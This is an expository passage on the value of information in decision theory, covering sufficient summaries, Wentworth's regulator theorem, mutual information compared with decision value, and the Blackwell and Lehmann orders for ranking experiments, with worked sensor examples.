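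#### How the problems fit together

The number of possible problems does not determine how large the summary must be. With k possible thresholds, the range of p is divided into k + 1 parts, and the operator only needs to record which part contains p. This takes log₂(k + 1) bits, or 10 bits for 1,023 thresholds, instead of a separate answer for each threshold. But if someone may ask for the result of any one of 1,023 independent fair coin tosses, and the answer must be right, the summary needs 1,023 bits. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that two families of problems can require different amounts of information, depending on how the problems overlap, even when both families distinguish the same pairs of states and their individual problems are equally hard.

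Similarly, a question that comes late can increase the amount of data needed. De Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, considers m independent streams of noisy measurements, each with mean +Δ or −Δ. After sampling stops, someone asks for the sign of one stream's mean, and the answer must meet a fixed limit on errors. De Heide proved that the smallest average sample size, with all combinations of signs weighted equally, is exactly m times the size needed for one stream. The proof turns any procedure for m streams into a procedure for one by simulating the measurements from the others. Each stream must therefore receive at least as many measurements on average as it would need on its own. De Heide cautions that the factor m does not apply to unknown questions in general, because it depends on each measurement helping with only one stream.

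A hint about the upcoming problem can reduce what the decision-maker must keep. If the operator learns in advance that t will be below 0.5, all posteriors above 0.5 can share a label. *What Must Survive?* (2026) studies such hints for tasks that each require computing a linear function of the data. The best hints group tasks that need similar information, but finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

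#### A retailer with an unknown price

Thresholds also arise in decisions with more than two actions. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions*, describe a retailer who forecasts demand for an item, sells it at a price of 1 and buys it at a wholesale price c that changes daily. The retailer should keep adding stock as long as the chance of selling one more unit is above c. If c is known in advance, the retailer needs to keep only one number from the forecast, the stock level at which this chance falls to c. If c is known only later and can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the retailer needs this number for every c, and together these numbers make up the whole distribution of demand.

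Gopalan and colleagues call a set of averages sufficient for a family of losses if it determines a nearly optimal action for every loss in the family. If the losses are even powers of the error, up to the sixth for example, the averages of the first six powers of demand are enough. For all losses that are convex in demand and do not change too steeply, coming within ε of the best result takes on the order of ε^(−2/3) averages, up to logarithmic factors. Without convexity, it takes on the order of 1/ε. *Omnipredictors* (2021) points out that if the outcome is yes or no, the best action under any loss depends only on the probability of a yes, so that one number is enough for every loss.

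### When only the posterior will do

The threshold example is a special case of a general result. A family of decision problems is rich if, for any two different posteriors the data can produce, it contains a problem in which no action is optimal for both. If there are finitely many records, each with positive probability, and the decision-maker may face any problem in a rich family, then a summary allows optimal action in every problem exactly when it determines the posterior. The smallest such summary is the posterior, up to relabelling.

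For the proof, suppose a summary gives the same label to two records with different posteriors. In the problem that separates them, the two records have no optimal action in common, so whatever the decision-maker does on seeing this label is suboptimal for at least one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an optimal random choice can only mix optimal actions. So the summary has to distinguish different posteriors. It doesn't have to distinguish anything else, because the posterior determines the expected payoff of every action.

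Yes-or-no decisions alone are rich enough, for any finite number of states. Given two different posteriors p and q, let "no" pay 0 and let "yes" pay

p(s) − q(s) − c, where c = ½ Σₛ (p(s)² − q(s)²),

in state s. The expected payoff of "yes" is then ½ Σₛ (p(s) − q(s))² under p, and minus the same amount under q. "Yes" is the only optimal action at p, and "no" is the only optimal action at q. This may seem surprising, since with more than two states yes-or-no decisions are too few to establish the Blackwell order between two arbitrary experiments. But a summary comes from the data themselves, so to show that it loses value one only needs to find two records that it should not have merged.

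The family of all finite decision problems is also rich. De Heide concludes from this that if every record leads to a different posterior, a summary that must serve all decisions cannot compress the records.

### Wentworth's version of the regulator theorem

Wentworth applied this result to regulators in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). A regulator first receives data X and stores a summary of them, the model M. It then receives further information Y, which determines the payoffs, and acts on M and Y. Wentworth concludes that M must be the posterior of the system's state given X, up to relabelling. This conclusion requires the regulator to act optimally, to store what it needs from X until Y arrives, and to store as little information as possible. The possible values of Y must also produce a rich enough family of problems.

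The operator's example shows that all four conditions are necessary. Without the demand for optimality, the operator can round the posterior to seven bits, or keep nothing and accept a larger loss. Without the delay, the operator knows t when the readings arrive and can look up the action in a table of readings and costs. An optimal operator whose actions don't vary unnecessarily still behaves as if they had first calculated the posterior, but nothing has to store it. If there is no need to save memory, the operator can keep the full log of readings in order. The operator can calculate the posterior from this log, but the log is a recording. Calling it a model would make every archive a model of whatever it records. If t is fixed in advance, the operator needs to keep only one bit.

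Wentworth's proof assumes that the optimal strategy is unique and defines a rich family as one in which different posteriors call for different optimal play. That definition is too weak if there are ties. In the three-box example, any two records have different sets of optimal guesses, yet the summary can merge any two of them. The condition must be that no action is optimal for both posteriors.

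Wentworth also treats Y as independent of the system. If Y provides evidence about the state, the posterior is still enough as long as Y depends on X only through the state, because the regulator can then update the posterior by Bayes' rule. The posterior would not be enough if, for instance, Y could require the regulator to report which of the two readings came first.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that Wentworth's theorem is only a corollary of the fact that the posterior is the minimal summary of what the data imply about the state. Wentworth replied that the criticism was right about the original regulator theorem and at least partly right about the new one. The criticism seems fair as mathematics, since the proof takes only a few lines. But Wentworth added an account of when a regulator would have reason to store the posterior.

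*Natural Abstraction* raises a more substantial objection about what "up to relabelling" leaves out. Suppose two people with different priors both store 7 as the number of heads in ten tosses. Their posteriors differ, so the stored 7 cannot by itself be either posterior. The missing part of each posterior is in the rule that turns the stored number into actions. To act optimally for every payoff, this rule must reflect what each number implies about the coin. *Natural Abstraction* therefore concludes that the memory and the decision rule together contain the posterior, but the memory alone need not. The part in the decision rule can be built in before any data are seen.

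### Payoffs that depend on part of the state

Often the payoff depends on only part of the state. Statisticians call the other part a nuisance parameter, because it affects the data but not the payoff. With a fixed prior, the expected payoff depends only on the posterior of the relevant part, so the decision-maker has to keep only that posterior.

Suppose the room with the operator's machine is equally likely to be hot or cool, and an accurate thermometer shows which. In a hot room 70 per cent of machines are faulty, and in a cool one 30 per cent. After signal 1 from the sensor, the machine has a 0.53 chance of being fine if the room is hot and a 0.86 chance if it is cool. The operator needs the thermometer to find the right probability, but can then forget the temperature unless a later decision depends on it, such as one about another machine in the same room.

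Statisticians disagree about what makes a statistic sufficient for part of the state when no prior is fixed. For the whole state, *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) lists definitions based on simulating the data, on posteriors and on performance in decisions, which agree in finite problems. Hájek's *On Basic Concepts of Statistics* reports that Andrei Kolmogorov proposed extending the posterior definition to part of the state. Under his proposal, a statistic is sufficient for the relevant part if, for every prior over the whole state, the posterior of that part depends on the data only through the statistic.

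Hájek proved that any statistic that meets this definition is sufficient for the whole state, so the definition is no weaker than ordinary sufficiency. If a statistic T is not sufficient for the whole state, there are two records with the same value of T and two states whose likelihood ratio differs between the records. If the relevant part differs between these states, a prior that gives each state probability ½ produces different posteriors for the relevant part after the two records, so T fails Kolmogorov's definition. If the relevant part is the same in both states, there is a third state in which it is different. The likelihood ratio of the third state to at least one of the first two must differ between the records, because otherwise the ratio of the first two would be the same for both records. A prior that gives each state in that pair probability ½ then makes T fail.

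For example, a summary that meets Kolmogorov's definition must keep the thermometer reading, because the definition covers every prior, including those under which machines in hot rooms are more likely to be faulty. Under such a prior, the temperature is evidence about the machine.

Hájek's own definition has two requirements. The distribution of the statistic must depend only on the relevant part of the state. There must also be a set of weights for each value of the relevant part such that, after averaging over the nuisance part with these weights, the statistic is sufficient for the resulting family of distributions. The sensor's signal meets both requirements if its error rates are the same at every temperature, since one can use the same weights for hot and cool rooms whether the machine is fine or faulty. Hájek showed that if the loss is convex in the decision, someone who judges each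 rule by its expected loss at the worst value of the nuisance part loses nothing by using only such a statistic. Someone who judges by the worst case can therefore ignore the thermometer, while someone with the prior above should read it, and no definition of sufficiency can settle which standard they should use.

Hájek later noticed a flaw in this definition. For a normal sample with unknown mean and spread, the sample mean and sample variance are sufficient for the whole state. Under the definition, however, they are not sufficient for the mean alone, because their distribution also depends on the spread. Hájek corrected this by counting a statistic as sufficient for the relevant part if it meets the two requirements for some larger part that includes the relevant one. A stricter definition, which Hájek takes from Erich Lehmann, also requires that the rest of the data, given the statistic,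 depend only on the nuisance part. *On the definition of informative vs. ignorable nuisance process* (2019) discusses Donald Fraser's 1956 definition, which one can apply only after specifying the nuisance part exactly.

### Whether every payoff should count

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has objected to defining useful information by its value across all possible payoff functions. For any piece of information, one can construct a payoff function that makes it useful, so the definition cannot separate information that is relevant in the ordinary sense from information that is not.

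The objection holds for anything that changes the posterior, as the yes-or-no payoffs above show. It does not apply to details such as the order of the coin tosses, because no payoff that depends only on the coin can make the order useful. But which details a summary can drop depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the machine's serial number, a payoff could depend on whether that number is even, so a summary for all payoffs would have to keep any information the data contain about it.

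Shah mentioned restricting the class of payoff functions as a possible remedy. If the cost t of running the machine is always between 0.5 and 0.8, the operator can merge mixed readings with two 2s, and one bit is enough again. The restriction needs justification, but there are often good grounds for one, such as a known range of prices or a natural order among the actions.

The other remedy is to put a penalty on each bit and keep only the distinctions whose value exceeds their penalty. Suppose t is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. If the operator can keep only two labels, the best choice is to record whether both readings were 2s. This loses nothing when t is 0.2, but loses 0.025 when t is 0.5, for an average loss of 0.0125. A third label is worth adding only if its penalty is less than 0.0125.

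Shah doubted that such repairs would favour decision theory, since one could also apply them to Claude Shannon's measure of information. An example from Soltanalian suggests what payoffs add. Suppose the data reveal the results of two independent fair coin tosses, and the only future task is to predict the first. A summary that keeps both results contains one bit that serves no task. Mutual information with the pair of results counts both bits equally, so we need the payoffs to tell which bit to drop.

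## Why bits of information do not measure usefulness

Mutual information behaves like value in one respect: garbling an experiment never raises it, as the convexity of negative entropy has already shown. This is the data-processing inequality, and Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves it from the rules of entropy alone. Let I(S; X) be the mutual information between the state S and a signal X, and let Y be a garbling of X. Someone who sees both signals has

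I(S; X, Y) = I(S; X) + I(S; Y | X)

bits about the state, where the last term is what Y adds for someone who already knows X. Once X is known, Y is pure noise, so this term is zero. Someone who then forgets X and keeps only Y cannot become less uncertain on average, so I(S; Y) is at most I(S; X).

van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, derives the inequality from decision theory instead. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability for each state and loses −log₂ of the probability given to the true one. The best forecast is the posterior, and its expected loss is the posterior's entropy. A signal therefore reduces the expected loss by exactly the mutual information. Since garbling cannot raise value in any decision problem, it cannot raise mutual information.

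Mutual information is the value of an experiment in one particular decision problem. An experiment with high value in that problem may have low value in others.

### Two sensors

Suppose there are two equally likely states. Sensor A always gives a reading, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Sensor B shows the true state 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gives no reading.

| | Sensor A | Sensor B |
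|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the state | 0.531 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Value if a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Value if a correct guess pays 1, a wrong one costs 10 and abstaining pays 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Either reading from A leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. B leaves none when it gives a reading and 1 bit when it doesn't, or 0.4 bits on average. In the first problem, B's owner guesses blindly 40 per cent of the time and is right half of those times, so B's value is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. In the second, acting on A's reading would give an average payoff of 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so A's owner should always abstain. B's owner can guess when there is a reading and abstain when there is none.

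Neither sensor is a garbling of the other, because each is worth more than the other in one of these problems. We can also see this directly, since B sometimes proves which state is true, and no processing of A's readings can do that. A matches the state 90 per cent of the time, while no processing of B's signals can match it more than 80 per cent of the time.

Bits do limit how accurate a guess can be. By Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, if a guess between two states is wrong with probability r, then a yes-or-no variable with probability r has at least as much entropy as the uncertainty that the signal leaves. This gives a lower bound on the error rate of 10 per cent for A, which the best guess from A attains. The bound for B is about 8 per cent, but the best guess from B is wrong 20 per cent of the time, because all the remaining uncertainty falls on the occasions without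 a reading.

### More bits under every prior

Mutual information depends on the prior, so one might suspect that B's lead in bits is an accident of equally likely states. It isn't. Nair (2009), in *Capacity regions of two new classes of 2-receiver broadcast channels*, compared sensors of these two kinds for all error rates and priors. If A is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the comparison depends on how often B gives no reading:

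| B gives no reading | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% of the time | A is a garbling of B |
| 20% to 36% | A is not a garbling of B, but B carries at least as many bits about the state and about anything that affects the signals only through the state |
| 36% to 47% | B carries at least as many bits about the state under every prior, but not about everything that affects the signals through it |
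| 47% to 100% | A carries more bits if the states are equally likely, and B carries more if one state is rare enough |

B gives no reading 40 per cent of the time, which puts it in the third row. Whatever the prior, it carries at least as many bits about the state as A, but A is still the better sensor for a simple guess.

The third row also means that B can carry fewer bits than A about a cause of the state. Suppose, as before, that 70 per cent of machines in hot rooms and 30 per cent of machines in cool rooms are faulty, and that hot and cool rooms are equally common. Sensor A then provides 0.075 bits about whether a room is hot or cool, and B provides 0.071.

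### Which errors matter

Mutual information also does not reflect which state a sensor gets wrong. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two equally likely states. One sensor always recognises state 2 but misses state 1 in 10 per cent of cases. The other always recognises state 1 but misses state 2 in 10 per cent of cases. Both carry 0.758 bits. If a correct guess is worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the first sensor has an expected value of 1.40 and the second 1.45.

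For an engineer who wants to send messages, the two are equally good, because the sender can swap the inputs that stand for the two messages. Shannon's 1958 comparison of channels therefore allows processing of the input as well as the output. A decision-maker can't change the input, because the machine is already faulty or fine when the sensor reads it. Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, looked for a class of payoffs for which ranking by value would agree with Shannon's comparison. They proved that no such class exists for two equally likely states and two signals.

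### Merging states

The main result of Rauh and colleagues concerns what happens when one describes the state more coarsely. In terms of a machine, their example has three states and two tests, each of which either sounds an alarm or stays silent:

| State | Probability | Chance of alarm, test 1 | Chance of alarm, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Worn belt | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
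| Cracked shaft | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The chance of an alarm from test 1 depends only on whether the shaft is cracked. If we merge the first two states into "shaft intact", the chance of an alarm from test 2 in the merged state is the average of 0 and 2/3, which is 1/3, the same as for test 1. The two tests are therefore equivalent as experiments about the shaft. Test 1 is nevertheless more useful in some decisions, even though test 2 also helps to tell a worn belt from a fine machine and carries 0.656 bits about the detailed state, compared with 0.311 for test 1.

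But suppose the operator can replace only one part, and the payoff is 1 for replacing a worn belt or a cracked shaft and 0 otherwise. With test 1, the operator should replace the shaft after an alarm and the belt after silence. Each choice is right half the time, so the test's value is 1/2. With test 2, the belt and the shaft are equally likely to be at fault after an alarm, but the chance of a worn belt after silence is only 1/4, so the test's value is 3/8. Much of the information from test 2 is that the machine is fine, in which case neither replacement has a payoff.

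So test 2 ranks at least as high as test 1 about the merged state, but not about the detailed state. If we add a little noise to test 1, test 2 ranks strictly higher about the merged state, but test 1 is still worth more in the repair problem. An experiment that ranks at least as high as another about the detailed state must also do so about the merged state. The same garbling rule works after merging, because merging only averages rows of the two tables.

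In a second example from Rauh and colleagues, the test that carries more bits is worth less. The three states are now equally likely. Test 2 sounds an alarm exactly when something is wrong, while test 1 always sounds one for a cracked shaft and does so half the time otherwise. The operator can take an action that gains 1 if the belt is worn, loses 1 if the shaft is cracked and has no effect on a fine machine. Test 2 carries 0.918 bits but is worth nothing, because a gain and a loss are equally likely after an alarm. Test 1 carries 0.252 bits and is worth 1/6, because the absence of an alarm rules out a cracked shaft, so the operator can act without risking a loss.

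Rauh and colleagues call these results paradoxical. Shah argued that they are not, because the two rankings apply to different decision problems. The ranking for the merged state applies only when payoffs depend solely on whether the shaft is cracked. In the repair problem, the payoff from replacing the belt also depends on whether the belt is worn, so this ranking does not apply.

Giving belt replacement its average payoff, 1/2, whenever the shaft is intact restates the repair problem accurately for the merged state under test 1, but not under test 2. Neither signal from test 1 changes the relative chances of a fine machine and a worn belt, but after silence in test 2 the machine is three times as likely to be fine as to have a worn belt.

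Rauh and colleagues also describe test 1 as a coarse-grained version of test 2, which keeps only the merged state, draws a new detailed state at random to match, and applies test 2 to that. This coarse-graining never increases mutual information, but here it increases value. Shah saw little point in comparing the real test with one whose signals arise differently. That seems right if only test 2 exists. But if an operator can buy either test, the example is a good reason not to choose by counting bits.

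### When bits do measure value

For some decision-makers, mutual information does measure a sensor's usefulness. One example is a gambler who bets repeatedly on the state, doubling the stake when right and losing it when wrong, and who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. With sensor A, the gambler should stake 80 per cent of current wealth on the state shown. With sensor B, the gambler should stake everything when there is a reading and nothing otherwise. Wealth then grows by a factor of 2^0.531 per round with A and 2^0.6 with B, where the exponents are the sensors' mutual information in bits. But a gambler who bets only once and wants the highest expected wealth should choose A, which multiplies wealth by 1.8 on average, compared with 1.6 for B.

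Jiao, Courtade and colleagues offer a more general argument for bits in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014). They measure the benefit of a signal by how much it reduces the expected loss in some decision problem. They require that this benefit never rise when someone replaces the state with a summary that keeps everything relevant to the signal, for example by merging two states with the same signal probabilities. They proved that with three or more states, mutual information is the only such measure that meets the requirement, up to a constant factor. With two states, the requirement also allows the average gain in any convex function of the posterior that treats the two states alike.

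Suppose a machine is fine with probability 1/2 and otherwise has one of two equally likely faults. A sensor detects both faults but does not distinguish between them. If a forecaster's loss is the squared error of the forecast probabilities, summed over the states, the sensor reduces the expected loss by 0.375. If the forecaster treats the two faults as one state, the reduction rises to 0.5, although the sensor is the same. With logarithmic loss, the reduction is 1 bit in both cases.

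The requirement is reasonable for someone who wants a general measure of dependence, but much less so for someone with a practical decision to make. Swapping the names of two states loses no information, so the requirement implies that a swap cannot change the benefit. This fails in the example where a correct guess is worth 2 in one state and 1 in the other, and in any problem where missing a fault is worse than a false alarm.

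### Measures that respect the Blackwell order

No single number can replace the Blackwell order, but a measure of information should at least not contradict it, which means it should never be higher for a garbling than for the original experiment. Value in any fixed decision problem meets this condition, and so does mutual information. The detection rate for faults does not, since the loose contact in the operator's sensor garbled the signal but raised that rate.

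Checking every ranked pair of experiments would be impractical. Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, found conditions that one can check at each experiment separately. A continuous and differentiable measure F respects the Blackwell order exactly when:

- relabelling the signals does not change F;
- splitting a signal at random into two, in the same proportions in every state, does not change F;
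- replacing a small share of one signal with another, at the same rate in every state, never raises F.

If x is the signal that loses probability and y the one that gains it, the last condition is

Σₛ P(x | s) [∂F/∂P(y | s) − ∂F/∂P(x | s)] ≤ 0.

The loose contact is a replacement of this kind. When it turns 1 per cent of the operator's signal 1s into signal 2s, mutual information falls by about 0.005 bits.

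To see why small replacements are enough, let Q = PM be a garbling of P, and give the two experiments separate sets of signals. Let a third experiment run P with probability 1 − t and Q with probability t. As t rises from 0 to 1, Q's signals replace each of P's signals in the proportions given by M, which are the same in every state. Every step is a combination of small replacements, so F never rises as t increases.

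For a measure that averages some function of the posterior, the conditions require only that the function be convex. Two such measures can still disagree on pairs that the Blackwell order does not rank. The variance of the posterior probability is 0.16 for sensor A and 0.15 for sensor B, so A ranks higher by this measure, although B has higher mutual information. Rényi divergences, which measure how much the signal distributions in two states differ, also respect the Blackwell order and are important for comparing large samples.

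Lehmann's order is harder for a measure to respect than Blackwell's, because it compares experiments only in monotone decision problems and therefore ranks more pairs. The measure must also not rise when a signal is replaced with the next higher one only in low states, or with the next lower one only in high states. Cheng and Kim proved that mutual information respects Lehmann's order under every prior that gives each state a positive probability. Economists call mutual information the entropy cost when they use it, as Christopher Sims did, to model the cost of attention.

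The squared-error measure can rise, indicating a more informative experiment, even when the experiment has become no more useful for monotone decisions. Suppose there are three states (low, middle and high) and two equally likely signals. The posteriors, taken from Cheng and Kim's counterexample, are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 after the lower signal, and 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10 after the higher one. Now let 5 per cent of the higher signals in the high state turn into lower ones. This cannot help in any monotone decision problem, and mutual information falls by about 0.002 bits. But the average sum of the squared posterior probabilities rises from 0.5950 to 0.5955.

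This happens because squared error also depends on how a forecast divides probability among the wrong states. If the high state is true, the forecast after the higher signal has a squared error of 1.535, mostly because it puts 0.85 on the middle state. The forecast after the lower signal has an error of 1.355, although it gives the high state half as much probability. Logarithmic loss depends only on the probability given to the true state, so it is lower after the higher signal.

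## Comparing experiments for restricted classes of decisions

One experiment ranks above another in the Blackwell order only if it is worth at least as much in every decision problem. Leaving out problems that will never arise weakens this requirement, so more pairs of experiments can be ranked. Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argued that the full requirement is too strong even for simple measurements. He studied location experiments, in which the signal is the state plus noise that has the same distribution in every state.

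Suppose a fine thermometer's error is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 degrees, and a coarse thermometer's error anywhere from −0.75 to 0.75. If the temperature can be any number, the coarse thermometer is a garbling of the fine one only if its error has the same distribution as the fine error plus independent noise. That noise would have to stay within 0.25 degrees of zero, because otherwise the sum would sometimes fall outside the coarse thermometer's range. The sum would then have a density of 1 throughout the middle half degree, but the coarse error has a density of 2/3 over its whole range, so the coarse thermometer is not a garbling of the fine one. Yet an even worse thermometer, with an error equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 degree, is a garbling of the fine one, because one can produce its readings by tossing a coin to decide whether to add half a degree to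 the fine reading or subtract it.

Blackwell's theorem implies that the coarse thermometer is better for some decision. One example is a bet on whether the first decimal digit of the true temperature is below 5, which is irrelevant to someone deciding how much to cool a room. Suppose all temperatures in a long range are equally likely. After a fine reading, the possible temperatures span exactly one degree, so the digit is equally likely to be low or high and the reading doesn't help. After a coarse reading, they span a degree and a half, which usually includes more temperatures of one kind than the other, so the best guess is right 58 per cent of the time on average.

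### Lehmann's order

Cooling a room is a monotone decision problem, because higher actions suit higher states. More precisely, if the higher of two actions has at least as large a payoff as the lower one in some state, the same is true in every higher state. If its payoff is strictly larger, it is also strictly larger in every higher state. Economists call such payoffs single-crossing.

Signals also need an order. An experiment has the monotone likelihood ratio property if

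P(x | s) P(x′ | s′) ≥ P(x′ | s) P(x | s′)

for all signals x < x′ and states s < s′. A higher signal then favours higher states over lower ones, whatever the prior. In a monotone problem, the decision-maker can therefore choose an optimal action that never falls as the signal rises.

Lehmann compared experiments with this property by matching their percentiles. Let F(x | s) be the probability that P gives a signal of at most x in state s, and G(y | s) the same for Q. For each signal y of Q, let T(y, s) be the signal of P at the same percentile in state s, so that

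F(T(y, s) | s) = G(y | s).

P ranks above Q in Lehmann's order if, for every y, T(y, s) never falls as s rises. P's signals then follow the state more closely than Q's do. For the two thermometers, T(y, s) = (2y + s)/3, which rises with s, so the fine thermometer ranks above the coarse one. If the signals are discrete, one first spreads each evenly over an interval, which adds no information.

Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, found an equivalent condition in terms of noise. If P has the monotone likelihood ratio property, it ranks above Q exactly when adding noise to P's signals can produce Q. The noise may depend on the state, but it must push signals up more in lower states. Formally, if M(y | x, s) is the probability of turning signal x into y in state s, then for each x, the probability that the new signal is at or below any given y must never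 fall as s rises. Some such restriction is necessary because noise that could depend on the state in any way could turn any experiment into any other.

### An example with three states

Two experiments on three equally likely states each give signal 1 or signal 2:

| State | Chance of signal 2 from P | Chance of signal 2 from Q | Payoff of a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.4 | +1 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
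| High | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1 |

Q differs from P only in the low state, where signal 1 is changed to signal 2 a quarter of the time. Because this noise raises signals only in the lowest state, P ranks above Q in Lehmann's order. But Q is not a garbling of P. In a garbling of P, as in Blackwell's own three-state example, the middle state's probability must be the average of the other two. For Q that average is 0.6, but the middle probability is 0.5.

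The bet in the last column shows the difference. Declining it pays 0. With P, the bet has an expected payoff of zero after either signal, so P is worth 0. With Q, betting after signal 2 gives (0.4 − 1.0 + 0.8)/3, so Q is worth 0.067. The problem is not monotone, because the advantage of betting goes from positive to negative and back.

If the bet instead pays −2, 0 and +1 in the three states, the problem is monotone. P is then worth 0.133 and Q is worth nothing.

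Q can never be worth more than P in a monotone problem. Suppose that Q's owner acts only after signal 2. P's owner can also act after signal 2, but to imitate Q perfectly would also have to act after signal 1 a quarter of the time if the state is low, and never if it is middle or high. P's owner can't do this without knowing the state, but has no reason to want to. If acting is worse than not acting in the low state, then not acting after signal 1 is at least as good as this plan in every state. Otherwise, because the problem is monotone, acting is at least as good as not acting in all three states, so P's owner should act after both signals.

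Kim's proof extends this argument to any number of signals and actions. For any outcome of the random draws, imitating Q would mean taking lower actions in higher states. In a monotone problem, some fixed action does at least as well as such a plan in every state. Kim includes this property in the definition of a monotone problem, so the actions don't have to be numbers. For instance, a seller's action can be a menu of quantities and prices.

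Kim also reports a result by Ian Jewitt that makes Lehmann's order easier to check. Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, P ranks above Q exactly when Q is a garbling of P for every pair of states taken separately. In the example, each pair has its own garbling rule:

| Pair of states | Chance of reporting 2 after signal 1 | Chance of reporting 2 after signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low and middle | 0.33 | 0.67 |
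| Low and high | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Middle and high | 0 | 1 |

Blackwell's order would require one rule for all three pairs, while Lehmann's order only requires that P's ROC curve never fall below Q's for any pair.

Cheng and Kim call the change from P to Q in this example a reverse signal replacement. They proved that small steps of this kind connect any two experiments that Lehmann's order ranks, and that every experiment along the way has the monotone likelihood ratio property.

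Combining two experiments that have that property can produce one that lacks it. *Complementary Information Sources* combines P with another experiment that gives signal 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and also has the property. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two the decision-maker sees, and the decision-maker knows the result. The likelihoods of the two signal 2s have the ratios 0.5, 1.2 and 1.125, which rise and then fall, so neither signal is clearly the higher one. The paper concludes that no ordering of the four signals restores the property.

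### Other kinds of monotone payoff

Lehmann's own class of problems was not the single-crossing one. He followed Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin, who in 1956 had studied problems in which each state has an ideal action, the ideal action rises with the state, and the payoff falls as the action moves away from it. Such payoffs need not be single-crossing. Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, give the example of a firm that chooses its capacity before it knows demand. Suppose it sells at a price of 1, pays 0.1 per unit of capacity, and has higher production costs when demand is high:

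| | Capacity 9 | Capacity 10 | Capacity 12 | Capacity 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if demand is 10 and unit cost 0.1 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Profit if demand is 12 and unit cost 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The ideal capacity equals demand, so it rises with demand. But a capacity of 17 gives a higher payoff than a capacity of 9 when demand is low and a lower payoff when demand is high, which violates single crossing.

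Quah and Strulovici's interval dominance condition covers both classes. It applies to a pair of actions only if, in the lower state, the higher action is at least as good as the lower one and every action between them. The higher action must then be at least as good as the lower one in every higher state, and strictly better if it was strictly better in the lower state. The firm meets this condition. A capacity of 17 is worse than 10 when demand is low, so the condition does not restrict how 17 compares with 9 when demand is higher.

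They proved that if P ranks above Q in Lehmann's order, P has at least as high a value as Q for all payoffs that meet the condition. In fact, for any way of acting on Q in which higher signals lead to higher actions, there is a way of acting on P that gives at least as high a chance of exceeding any given payoff in every state. This matters when one person decides for many. Suppose a fund manager divides a pool of money between a safe and a risky asset for investors who differ in their priors and their attitudes to risk. A manager who switches from Q to P can choose a new policy that leaves none of the investors worse off.

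Fixing the prior does not allow more pairs of experiments to be ranked if the ranking must hold for all single-crossing payoffs. Quah and Strulovici show this by multiplying the payoffs in each state by a positive number, which has the same effect as changing the prior. The payoff differences between actions keep their signs, so the problem is still single-crossing. To rank more pairs, we must restrict the payoffs further as well as fix the prior.

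*The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems* (Athey and Levin, 2001) gives conditions for ranking experiments for several classes of payoffs. One is the supermodular class, in which the advantage of a higher action over a lower one never shrinks as the state rises. For this class, the condition compares the decision-maker's beliefs after learning only that the signal is in the top 10 per cent, or any other top share. Experiment P ranks above experiment Q if, for every such share, the probability that the state is above any given level is at least as high under P as under Q.

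For example, suppose that P gives signal 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 in the low, middle and high states, and Q with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the advantages of acting in the three states. If the states are equally likely and the decision-maker acts after signal 2, the expected payoff with P exceeds that with Q by 0.1(d₂ − d₁)/3. This is never negative for supermodular payoffs, so P ranks above Q for them. Lehmann's order does not rank P above Q, because Q distinguishes the middle state from the high one better. If the advantages are −0.1, −1 and +1, which is single-crossing but not supermodular, P is worth 0.027 and Q 0.057. The supermodular ranking also depends on the prior, and fails if the middle state is more likely than the low one.

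Other classes of decisions require other comparisons of beliefs. For a risk-averse investor choosing between a safe and a risky project, the advantage of investing is a concave function of the return, so the relevant comparison is how risky the return still looks after a favourable signal. Athey and Levin also derived Lehmann's order from their general result and interpreted it in terms of hypothesis tests. If two tests are adjusted to be equally likely to give a positive result in any chosen threshold state, the better test in Lehmann's order gives a positive result at least as often in every higher state and no more often in every lower one.

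#### Several decisions from one source

All these results compare experiments one decision at a time. *Complementary Information Sources* shows that the number of decisions can matter. In its example there are four equally likely states and three experiments, and in every single-crossing problem either A or B is worth at least as much as C. Two of these problems have the following values:

| | A | B | C |
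|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| Second problem | 0 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| Average, if one experiment serves both | 0.3625 | 0.3625 | 0.400 |

Someone who must use a single source for both problems should choose C, but someone who can choose between A and B separately for each problem does not need it. This distinction arises because a pair of single-crossing problems need not be equivalent to any one single-crossing problem. It would not arise for unrestricted decisions, because making two decisions at once is itself a decision problem, which the comparison already includes.

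### Problems with two actions

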